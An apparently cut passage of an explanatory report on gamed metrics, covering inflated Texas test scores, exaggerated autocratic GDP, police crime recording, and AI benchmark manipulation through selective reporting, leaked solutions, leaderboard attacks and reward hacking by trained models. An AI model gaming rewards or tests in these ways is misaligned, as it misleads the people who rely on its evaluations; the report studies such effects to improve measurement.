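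Between 1994 and 1998, the reading scores of white fourth-graders in Texas rose by 0.31 standard deviations on the state test but only 0.13 on NAEP, so more than half of the reported gain did not appear on the national test. Black and Hispanic pupils gained more than white pupils on the state test, up to 0.49, but together gained only 0.15 on NAEP.

The two tests also showed opposite trends in racial inequality. The reading gap between white and black fourth-graders grew slightly on NAEP, to a full standard deviation, but shrank on the state test, where by 1998 it was about half as large. A state that relied on its own test would have concluded that its policy was reducing the gap, when the gap had probably not narrowed at all.

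Some of the improvement was real. Fourth-grade mathematics scores on NAEP rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, well above the national increase. Gains on the state test were still much larger, though they were measured over a similar but not identical four-year period.

Changes in the pupils don't explain the difference well, because they should have affected both tests. Texas was excluding more pupils with disabilities and holding more pupils back a year, which may have inflated the NAEP gains too. Pupils probably tried less hard on a test that didn't count, but this would explain a growing difference only if their effort had fallen over time.

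Drift in the state test's difficulty is harder to dismiss. Texas used new questions every year, and if they had become easier, scores would have risen without any learning or gaming. The weakest pupils would have gained most, since the strongest were already close to full marks. The state tried to keep the difficulty constant by including trial questions that linked one year's test to the next. Texas teachers may also have taught useful material that the state test covered and NAEP didn't. Klein and colleagues doubt that reading and mathematics could differ so much between Texas and the rest of the country, but they acknowledge they don't know what caused the difference.

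In a smaller study in 1997, Klein and colleagues gave three other tests, two in science and one in mathematics, to about 2,000 fifth-graders at 20 Texas schools a few weeks after the state test. Schools' average scores on these three tests correlated strongly with one another (0.71 to 0.88), but had almost no correlation with their averages on the state mathematics test (−0.07 to 0.03).

For individual pupils, the state test still correlated moderately with the other tests, at 0.42 to 0.53. It measured something about pupils, but apparently very little about which schools were better. Intensive test preparation at some schools would produce this pattern, and Texas teachers reported spending a great deal of class time on it. With only 20 schools, a measured correlation of 0 is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.4, but that is well below the correlations between the other tests.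 Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalise because the schools were all in one part of Texas and not a representative sample.

### Economic growth and night lights

Governments have a reason to exaggerate economic growth, and those without a free press or an opposition are more likely to get away with it. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official gross domestic product (GDP) figures with satellite measurements of each country's brightness at night. Night-time light tends to increase with economic activity, and a government can't easily fake it.

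Light and GDP are measured in different units, so Martinez couldn't subtract one from the other. Martinez instead used data from 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 to estimate how much reported GDP growth accompanies a given growth in light in democracies and in autocracies. The same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study, reports that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent. True growth of 2 per cent would then be reported as 2.7 per cent, and about a quarter of the reported growth would be false.

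That estimate uses democracies as the honest baseline. If democracies exaggerate as well, the true overstatement in autocracies is larger.

The two groups of countries also differ in other ways. For example, growth from mining may add less light than growth from building cities. Martinez found that differences in economic structure, urbanisation, access to electricity and the quality of statistical agencies did not account for the result. The timing is more persuasive evidence of exaggeration. An early version of the study, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017), reports that the difference was larger in years of low growth, before elections and after a country became ineligible for foreign aid. Governments have more reason to exaggerate at these times, and there is no obvious reason for the physical link between output and light to change at all of them.

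Satellite readings of night lights drift even though nobody optimises the lights. *Lost in Translation?* (2025), a review of economic research that uses these readings, explains that the older satellites passed over earlier in the evening as they aged, and that different satellites gave systematically different readings. Their sensors also had an upper limit, so bright city centres looked no brighter than dimmer suburbs.

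Errors that affect all countries equally can't create a difference between autocracies and democracies. The upper limit is more of a concern because it mostly affects rich countries, many of which are democracies. Their measured light grows too slowly, so their GDP seems to grow more for each unit of light. This would hide some of the exaggeration in autocracies. Random errors weaken the estimated link between light and GDP, so they could create a false difference if they were larger in democracies. The direction of Martinez's result is therefore better supported than the exact figure of 35 per cent.

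### Recorded crime in England and Wales

Crime statistics are the least conclusive of these cases, even though two independent measures exist. Police forces record crimes, and for years they were under pressure to show that the number was falling. The Crime Survey for England and Wales asks people whether they have been victims of crime, and the police don't control the answers.

The two sources cover different populations and offences. For example, the survey leaves out crimes against businesses and tourists. The ONS, the national statistics office, therefore compares only offences that both sources cover. The survey also asks victims whether they told the police. The Police Foundation's *Crime is up* (2018) explains that analysts can use the answers to estimate how many crimes people reported, then compare that estimate with the number the police recorded. A change in victims' willingness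 to go to the police should not affect this comparison.

According to a news story archived by News Sniffer, the statistics office warned early on that the fall in police-recorded crime might overstate the real decrease. Recorded crime in comparable categories had fallen by 33 per cent in five years.

HMIC, the body that inspects police forces, measured the discrepancy directly for its report *Crime Recording* (2014) by auditing 6,880 reported crimes from all 43 forces in England and Wales. The police had failed to record 19 per cent of them, equivalent to more than 800,000 crimes a year. The unrecorded share was 33 per cent for violence and 26 per cent for sexual offences. Inspectors also reviewed 3,246 decisions to cancel a recorded crime and judged 664 of them wrong, including more than 200 involving rape.

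All these errors lowered the crime figures, but that doesn't show why they happened. The inspectors looked for deliberate manipulation but found little hard evidence of it, and mostly blamed weak supervision and officers' poor knowledge of the recording rules. However, several forces admitted that pressure to meet targets had distorted their recording in the past. In a survey of more than 17,000 officers and staff, described by Public Sector Executive, 39 per cent of those responsible for recording decisions reported performance and other pressures.

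Drift could explain much of this gap. National recording rules came into force in 2002, and if officers' knowledge of them faded over the following decade, recorded crime would have fallen faster than real crime without any gaming. The audit can't show whether recording got worse because it covers only one moment. If the police had always missed 19 per cent of reports, the total would have been too low but the trend would have been right. Poor training and pressure could also have worked together, since a force trying to reduce recorded crime has little reason to correct mistakes that reduce it.

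The inspection changed forces' incentives by demanding that they record more of what victims reported. ONS's *Exploring diverging trends between the Crime Survey for England and Wales* (2024) notes that the two sources again appeared to diverge over the following decade. If forces record a larger share of reports, recorded crime will rise relative to the survey even when the number of crimes stays the same. A widening gap can therefore mean that a previously distorted metric is becoming less distorted.

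## Repeated attempts and selective reporting on public benchmarks

An AI developer can raise a benchmark score without improving its model by running the test many times and publishing only the best result. Each run can use a different variant of the model, a different prompt or a different scoring method. The developer does not have to train on the benchmark, and the published score is a real result from one of the runs.

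Reporting only the best of several scores inflates the result even when the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer tests 27 such variants, and their scores have normally distributed errors of the same size. The highest of 27 normal values is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score exceeds that variant's true score by about two standard errors. On a 500-question test, a model that truly solves 70 per cent has a standard error of about 2 points, so the developer could expect to publish about 74 per cent.

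That figure assumes the variants' errors are independent. On a fixed test, however, the variants all answer the same questions, so if the questions happen to be easy, they are easy for every variant. With a correlation of 0.75 between the errors, the expected gain halves to about 2 points.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that started in 2023, ranks models by votes. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores. A model with a 50-point lead over another beats it about 57 per cent of the time.

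In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) drew on records of 2 million of these contests. They found that providers could test several unreleased models at once under aliases and publish only the score of the model they chose. Between January and March 2025, just before Meta released Llama 4, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic labs.

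They could not see the scores of those variants, so they ran their own test. Several of them worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard, and they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so chance can easily explain the 17-point difference. But reporting only the best of many scores inflates the result even when the scores differ only by chance. With errors of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high.

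The two sides also disagree about how much providers gain. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures from their simulation, reporting a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objects that such results depend entirely on how much the simulated scores vary, which the researchers chose. Its own simulation puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

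*Feedback on Figure 7*, a note setting out LMArena's technical objections, gives two reasons why one variant may score highest. The variant may be better than the others, and helping developers find the best model is part of a benchmark's job. It may also have been lucky, in which case its advantage fades as new votes come in. If the leaderboard keeps the old votes and adds an equal number of new ones, the bias from luck falls by about half.

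This answer deals well with luck but less well with variants that really do win more votes, because votes are themselves a proxy for quality. Users in trials also preferred the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had to withdraw.

Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that LMArena's first reply did not address cherry-picking. Willison argued that hiding the other scores also keeps people from learning how good a company is at building useful models. LMArena has since said it will mark a score as provisional when the provider has tested more than ten variants in parallel. The score will stay provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive after release. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including permanent publication of every score.

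### How much room judges and prompts leave

Messing (2026) estimated the gain from real Arena data in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Messing repeatedly resampled 4,676 contests to see how much a model's score varied by chance, then calculated the expected advantage of the best of 27 scores. The advantage was 45 points with a median of only 163 contests per model. Chance variation shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so Messing projects an advantage of 10 points at 3,464 votes, the median for a model at launch.

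Messing's estimate, rescaled to 50 variants and 3,000 votes, is about 12 points, close to LMArena's 11. The gain from luck alone on the live leaderboard is therefore probably closer to 10 points than to 50 or 100.

A 10-point gain from selective reporting can change the order of closely matched models. Suppose a provider's models are all truly 10 points worse than a rival's. If each provider enters one model, the weaker provider ranks higher about 8 per cent of the time. That rises to about half the time if the weaker provider can pick the highest-scoring of 27 models.

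Many benchmarks use a language model as the judge instead of human voters, which lets a developer also shop around for a favourable judge and prompt. Messing calculated the best-of-27 advantage for this case too:

| Scoring method | Points gained, 163 contests per model | Points gained, 3,464 per model (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 45 | 10 |
| One judge, one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| Average of three judges and five prompts | 32 | 7 |

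Running more contests removes chance variation but not the quirks of a particular judge and prompt, so the single-judge figure barely falls. Averaging across judges gives a developer less room to select favourable results, but it leaves any bias the judges share. Messing's discussion gives 56 points as the inflation of Arena scores, but that figure is for a version scored by one language model on few contests, whereas the real Arena uses people.

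Those who report coding benchmark scores can similarly choose the harness, the program that gives a model its instructions and tools and runs it in a loop. Messing reanalysed results from 17 models and six harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The published confidence intervals, which reflect only repeated runs of the same tasks, distinguished the models in 4 of the 16 pairs ranked next to each other. Once Messing allowed for differences between harnesses, the intervals no longer distinguished the models in any of these pairs.

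The fit between model and harness varied with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. By the same arithmetic as before, choosing the best of six harnesses would add about 4.4 points. Customers get the benefit if the developer ships the model with that harness, but comparing its score with a rival's is misleading if the rival tried only one harness.

### The rise and withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

Chatbot Arena collects new votes every day, but with a fixed set of public tasks, the answers can also leak. This happened with SWE-bench Verified, which was for a time the standard test of AI coding.

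SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real problems that programmers reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and must write its own fix. It succeeds if its code passes a set of hidden tests. Some of those tests were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers reviewing each one, and in August 2024 released the 500 that passed review as SWE-bench Verified.

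Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons: faulty tests and leaked solutions.

The faulty tests reject correct solutions. Engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests required details that the problem never mentioned. In one case, they imported a function by a name the problem didn't give, so any solution that used a different name failed. Other tests checked for work outside the problem description, such as fixes for two further bugs that the original programmer had made at the same time.

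The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84 per cent. The best published score had reached 80.9 per cent, which left little room for fair progress. The audit did not cover 362 of the problems, so more could be faulty.

Leaked solutions, by contrast, raise scores. The problems and their fixes are public, and developers train models on public code. To test for memorisation, OpenAI had GPT-5 question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks. Gemini reproduced one fix when given little more than the task's identification number.

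Leaked information can also help a model pass faulty tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems, worth 6 points on the benchmark, that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not call for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that the parameter was added around that version of the software. Knowing the history of a popular project is useful to a programmer, but it won't help with a company's private code.

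The evidence for leaks is strong, but it doesn't show how many points they added to any model's score. OpenAI tested whether models remembered some of the tasks but did not estimate how this affected their total scores.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation too in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. An automated review with a final human check found 27 per cent of the tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers found 34 per cent broken.

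Some of these faults don't lower scores, because the tests were so lax that they passed incomplete work. By the automated count, about 23 per cent of tasks had other faults, which mostly make correct work fail. A model that failed all of those tasks could score at most 77 per cent. The leading model scored higher, so it must have passed some of them through good guesses, luck or memory.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic now mention signs of memorisation in footnotes to their coding scores but still publish the scores. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to disclose what reviewers checked and removed, any unstated requirements in its tests, and how models score on any cleaner subset. OpenAI did not release its verdicts on individual tasks in either audit, so outsiders can't calculate the subset scores.

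### Older benchmarks that held up

Reusing a public test does not always do this much damage. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two of the most popular benchmarks of the 2010s, did not become worthless, even though researchers used these collections of labelled pictures to compare image-recognition programs for almost a decade. Researchers routinely adjusted their models after seeing test results, which can produce adaptive overfitting, where a model gets better on those particular test pictures but not on others.

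Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) checked this by building new test sets from the same image sources, following the original instructions as closely as they could. Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the drop was equivalent to about five years of progress.

But the order of the models hardly changed. The newest models generally lost less accuracy than older ones, although they were built on the most tuning and should have lost the most if overfitting were the cause. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4 to 95.5 per cent, while a much weaker one fell from 85.6 to 73.1. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet.

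Recht and colleagues think the new pictures were slightly harder. For ImageNet, they recorded how many human annotators agreed that a picture showed the right object. Accuracy fell by 12 points on a test set that matched the original's level of agreement, but rose by 2 on one built from the pictures with the most agreement. A small decision about data cleaning could move accuracy by 14 points. The researchers can't rule out that overfitting lowered every model's accuracy by the same amount, because that would also leave the models' ranking unchanged.

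Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, provides a cleaner test. It randomly splits each competition's hidden answers into a public part and a private part. Entrants see their score on the public part each time they submit, and Kaggle uses scores on the private part to pick the winner at the end. Because the split is random, neither part should be harder than the other.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and found little overfitting. Even among the top tenth of submissions, the public score was usually within about 1 point of the private one. The few large gaps mostly came from competitions with tiny test sets or splits that were not really random. The researchers suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable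 minimum.

Part of this result follows from arithmetic. Of the 34 competitions scored by simple accuracy, the largest had about 35,000 submissions, but its public test had almost 250,000 examples, so the standard error was at most 0.1 percentage points. Picking the best of 35,000 equally good entries would add only about 0.4 points to the score. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so its standard error can be up to 22 times as large.

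Kaggle entrants also had little reason to inflate their public scores, since the private score decided who won. A company launching a model, by contrast, often benefits directly from a high public score. The Kaggle study is good evidence that reusing a test doesn't automatically cause overfitting, but weaker evidence about developers who want a high public score.

### The Ladder

Repeated testing can do far more damage when somebody deliberately exploits it. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on a leaderboard for yes-or-no questions. The attacker submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that scored above 50 per cent, and combines them by majority vote on each question. Each of these submissions agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and voting adds these small advantages together.

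With 4,000 hidden answers and 500 random submissions, the combined entry would score about 58 per cent and the best single submission about 52 per cent. Both would score 50 per cent on new questions, because the attacker knows nothing about the subject.

Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, shows a new score on the leaderboard only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. If the margin is 1 percentage point, the displayed score can improve at most about 100 times, however many submissions the entrant makes. An attacker therefore learns from most replies only that there was no clear improvement, which reveals very little about the hidden answers.

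Blum and Hardt prove that the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow as √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of test examples. The Ladder's error grows no faster than (ln(k)/n)^(1/3). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the first expression by 10 and the second by only 1.26. The protection has little effect on honest entrants. When Blum and Hardt applied a version of the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition, the rankings barely changed.

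Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who also worked on the Kaggle study, has used this result to explain why the old benchmarks lasted. If researchers pay attention to a test result only when it clearly beats the previous best, they are following the Ladder without knowing it. Recht and colleagues also suggest that most image models were too similar to allow much overfitting, but their data don't favour either explanation.

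The Ladder's guarantee weakens if one entrant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so 27 accounts could require 27 times as much data. A company that sees separate scores for 27 private variants is in much the same position as an entrant with 27 accounts.

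### Wrong scores and wrong rankings

Models kept their ImageNet rankings on new pictures, but not their scores. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of a benchmark. The essay also cites ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web pictures designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. Researchers retrained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

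An error that varies between models can make both their scores and their ranking wrong, but an error that is the same for every model affects only the scores. A researcher choosing between two methods needs only the ranking, while a manager deciding whether a model can handle bug reports unsupervised needs the score.

If no solutions had leaked, faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified would mostly be the first kind of error, because they reject correct work from every model. Leaks are the second kind, because their effect depends on what each developer trained on. Private testing on Chatbot Arena is also the second kind, because some providers tested many variants and others tested one. If every provider had tested 27, all their scores would have been inflated by a similar amount, and the ranking would have been distorted much less.

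Hardt does not think the earlier stability of rankings extends to language models. *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports his view that benchmarks are now fundamentally broken, though fixable, and gives three reasons.

ImageNet models all trained on the same pictures, whereas language models train on huge, mostly undisclosed collections of text. A weaker language model may rank above a stronger one because its training data contained more material like the test.

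Developers now combine many tasks into one ranking, which can make the order of two models depend on which others are in the list. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks out of three, and the benchmark ranks models by their average place. A leads, with an average of 1.33 against 1.67. If two weak models are added that come last on the first two tasks but land between B and A on the third, A's average place becomes 2, B's stays at 1.67, and B takes the lead.

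People struggle to evaluate models that are better than they are, and models used as judges favour their own answers. Statistical methods can correct a judge's bias with a small number of reliable human labels. But when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best of these methods reduces the number of labels needed by at most half.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, propose correcting for unequal preparation by giving every model the same training for a benchmark before testing it. Rankings largely agreed across benchmarks after this training, whereas without it even benchmarks of similar skills ranked models in contradictory orders. The method compares models' potential after the same preparation, so the top-ranked model may not be the one that works best as sold. It also requires training each model,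 which outsiders often cannot do with the leading commercial ones.

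## Measuring optimisation pressure and ranking metrics by it

There is no accepted scale for optimisation pressure, so there is no standard way to tell whether a model's training reward is under more pressure than a school's exam results. KL divergence comes closest, but it works only where researchers can compare the probabilities of outputs before and after optimisation. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) introduces indices of gaming, but only for settings where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Manheim compares ways of making metrics harder to game, but the comparison table uses plus signs, minus signs and hashes rather than numbers.

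A team can still rank its metrics if it separately estimates the pressure on each one and each one's fragility, which is how far the metric departs from the goal per unit of pressure.

### Indicators of pressure

| Indicator | What to record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Nats between the starting model and the optimised one | Gives the distance moved but not the direction |
| Number of attempts | Every run, variant or random seed that somebody scored before choosing | People forget or hide attempts |
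| Share of candidates kept | For example, 1 in 100 | Depends on what the candidates are |
| Weight in the reward or in pay | How much of the variation in the total comes from this metric | The official weight can mislead |
| Speed of feedback | Scores returned per week | Counts chances to learn, whether or not anyone uses them |
| Access to the scorer | Whether the optimiser sees only scores, sees the scoring code or controls some of the inputs | Has no natural unit |

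The first three indicators describe selection or change that has already happened, and all three can be expressed in nats. For a trained language model, developers sample its outputs, take the logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability after training to its probability before, and average the results. For the number of attempts, they use the best-of-n formula, which gives 2.7 nats for choosing the best of 41.

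*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) measures optimisation pressure by the share of candidates kept. Keeping a share α applies ln(1/α) nats of pressure, so keeping the top 1 in 41 applies 3.7 nats. This is about one nat more than choosing the best of 41 attempts, because more than a third of the time none of those attempts is in the top 1 in 41 of all possible attempts.

Amounts of selection in nats are comparable only when the things being selected are of the same kind. In the translation experiments, filtering the training data applied almost 5 nats of selection but seemed to distort the metrics less than choosing among finished translations, which applied at most 3.

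The last three indicators describe conditions that make a large response likely. Weight is the easiest to misread. Suppose a bonus formula weights two independent metrics at 50 per cent each, but the first typically varies by 1 point between employees and the second by 10. The second metric then determines almost every comparison. Choosing people by their total moves the first metric a tenth as far as the second, relative to each metric's own spread. The distortion index for AI systems also uses weights, so it has the same problem if a developer copies them from the reward formula.

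Fast feedback helps people learn what an organisation wants, and Manheim suggests that delayed rewards such as end-of-year bonuses may motivate them less. But fast feedback also helps people learn what the metric fails to check. A school that gets exam results once a year has one chance a year to learn this, whereas a training program can have thousands of chances in a single run.

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) measures the effect of access directly, by calculating how many extra results would change first place in several rankings. On a small set of tennis results, somebody who could choose both the players and the winner of each added match needed 9 matches. Somebody who could choose only the players, with the higher-rated one always winning, could not do it by adding 5 per cent more matches. On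 a set of basketball results, the first person needed 55 matches and the second needed 77. On votes from Chatbot Arena, 9 were enough either way. A team therefore can't assign extra access a fixed number of points, because its value depends on the metric.

### Equal pressure with unequal gaming

A robot experiment shows why pressure alone is a poor guide. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. All the training runs started from the same policy. Some used the score from Robometer, a model that estimates from camera images whether a robot has done its task. Others used the simulator's record of whether the drawer was open.

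Robometer training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2 per cent. It also raised the share of attempts in which the robot failed the task and opened the wrong drawer by 10.9 points, from 14.1 per cent. Training on the simulator's record raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. The Robometer policies ended up about as far from the starting policy, in KL divergence, as policies trained on rewards without this fault, so the difference in wrong-drawer failures came from the metric rather than from greater optimisation pressure.

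The effect also appeared on a physical robot. In 120 trials per condition, the wrong-drawer rate was 8.3 per cent before training, 24.2 per cent after Robometer training and 10.0 per cent after training on the simulator's record.

Ordinary accuracy checks did not reveal the fault. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85 per cent of the time, but most failures were easy to spot because the robot achieved almost nothing. When only failures involving the wrong drawer were counted, the figure was 54 per cent, barely better than chance.

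Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training with a KL penalty. In the ideal case, each outcome's new frequency is proportional to its old frequency multiplied by exp(score/τ), where a smaller τ means more pressure. A failure becomes more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace, even when real successes score higher still.

The table below applies the formula to frequencies close to the robot's starting ones. The scores, invented for illustration, are 0.8 for the right drawer, 0.7 for the wrong drawer and 0.2 for other failures.

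| Pressure (nats) | Right drawer | Wrong drawer | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 0.2 | 35% | 23% | 42% |
| 0.7 | 59% | 29% | 12% |
| 1.2 | 76% | 23% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 90% | 10% | 0% |

Wrong-drawer failures double because at first they mostly replace worse failures. They become rarer only when few other failures are left and they compete with successes. A single fragility figure measured over one range of pressure can therefore be wrong outside that range.

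The same reasoning gives developers a check they can run before training. They score a sample of the starting policy's attempts, then compare each type of failure with the attempts it could replace. In a second task, stacking a cube, the check flagged one of three arrangements of the objects. Training raised the rate of wrong-cube stacks from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and did not raise it in the other two. Luo and colleagues report that the check was right in all nine of their studies. It predicts whether a type of failure will become more common but not by how much, and it only covers types that developers have already thought of.

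### Grading reward models by overoptimisation

In language models, too, a metric's accuracy can be a poor guide to how well it holds up under optimisation. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the models trained with it. Reward models of similar accuracy could produce models that performed differently.

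A later study with a similar title grades fragility directly. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, ran best-of-n on mathematics questions. They fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve to the true score and to the reward model's score as pressure increased. Their degree of overoptimisation is

γ = (area between the two curves) / (area under the true-score curve).

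If the curves coincide, γ is 0. If the area under the true-score curve is 2 and the area between the curves is 1, γ is 0.5.

The study tested 14 reward models on 500 questions with up to 1,024 answers each, which corresponds to a maximum optimisation pressure of about 5.9 nats. It used the correctness of the final answer as the true score. With answers from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, γ ranged from 0.42 to 0.99. A lower γ was associated with better results after reinforcement learning, and γ explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in those results.

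A common type of test for reward models checks whether the model scores a person's solution above one written by an early version of GPT-4. Results on this type of test explained at most about 3 per cent of the variation in γ. The two kinds of solution differ so much in length and style that a reward model can tell them apart without checking the mathematics. A better test used three right and three wrong answers from a range of models, and a reward model passed only if it scored every right answer above every wrong one. Results on this test explained 94 per cent of the variation in γ.

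Measuring γ takes a lot of computation, because each reward model has to score more than 500,000 answers (1,024 for each of 500 questions). The result also depends on which model writes the answers. The two best reward models had grades of 0.42 and 0.46 with the mathematics model, but 0.44 and 0.35 with a general-purpose one, which reversed their order. Because γ summarises a whole curve, it doesn't show where the true score peaks.

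Kim and colleagues warn against designing tests only to predict γ. The test that best predicted γ in their study explained 74 per cent of the variation in reinforcement learning results, while another test explained 83 per cent. These figures come from only ten reward models, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The warning is still reasonable, because they measured γ with best-of-n, and a reward model may fail differently in reinforcement learning.

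### How little it takes to change a leaderboard

One way to measure a leaderboard's fragility is to count the changes needed to put a different model first. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) count how many of a benchmark's datasets a developer would have to include in training to bring a given model to the top.

Robustness is easy to calculate if the benchmark ranks models by their mean score. Suppose the leader averages 80 over ten datasets and a rival averages 74. The rival needs 60 more points in total to tie. If it scores 40 on its worst dataset and training on that dataset raises the score to 100, it gains all 60. The rival needs to train on only one dataset, so the benchmark's robustness against it is 1.

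Gordienko and colleagues compared four ways of combining scores. A median ranking uses each model's middle score. Under pairwise majority, the winner must match or beat each rival on at least half of the datasets. A model's mean win rate is the share of models it matches or beats, averaged over the datasets. They applied these rules to 22 models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and to 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks. The table gives the number of datasets the median model would need.

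| Ranking rule | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

A mean is easy to manipulate because a large lead on one dataset can make up for small losses on many others. A win rate counts a 50-point win the same as a 1-point win.

These figures describe a typical model, but the developers with the most to gain usually have a model already close to first place. On MMLU, 3 of the 22 models (14 per cent) could lead under the mean after training on at most five subjects, compared with 1 (5 per cent) under the win rate. Both counts include the model that was already leading, so two challengers could reach first place under the mean and none could under the win rate.

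The calculation assumes that training on a dataset produces a perfect score there and does no harm elsewhere, which makes manipulation look easier than it is. Gordienko and colleagues also prove that, when models are ranked by win rate, finding the set of datasets that takes the least effort to train on is computationally hard in general. This offers little protection, because standard software solved the problem exactly for both benchmarks. With a win rate, as with ranking by average place, the order of two models can also depend on which others are in the list. Partly for this reason, HELM, the evaluation project that supplied the MMLU scores, used a mean score for a new leaderboard in 2025.

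Oyarhoseini and colleagues instead count how many votes must change to replace the top-ranked model. They used 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models and estimated how much each vote contributed to the leader's advantage. Then they reversed or deleted the most influential votes one by one and recalculated the ranking. Reversing three votes or deleting five was enough to change the leader. The true minimum could be lower, because they chose votes by estimated influence and didn't try every combination.

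MT-Bench, a smaller set of 3,355 comparisons with more expert judging, needed 46 reversals or 92 deletions. Random changes had almost no effect on the overall Chatbot Arena ranking, so these counts measure how well a ranking resists someone who knows which votes matter.

A low count can occur simply because two models are equally good. Their order should then depend on a handful of votes, and a careful leaderboard would report a tie. Oyarhoseini and colleagues therefore also applied a stricter criterion, under which the lower model must overtake the higher one by more than the uncertainty in both scores. Meeting it took 13 times as many changes on average. At the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena, it took 12 reversed votes instead of one.

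The robustness score for each dataset averages three kinds of stability: first place, the confidence intervals and the overall order. Chatbot Arena scores 0.656 and MT-Bench 0.662, which suggests almost equal robustness. But for first place alone, Chatbot Arena scores 0.001 and MT-Bench 0.048. Both datasets score above 0.95 on the other two parts, so the average hides this difference. The count for first place is more useful to anyone who cares about who comes first.

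For a metric without a leaderboard, the equivalent count is the number of attempts a worthless system needs before its best score looks good. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, calculated this for metrics that evaluate programs for detecting unusual events in data such as spacecraft readings. Three random attempts were enough to game one metric, while others could not be gamed even with 41.

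### A worked ranking

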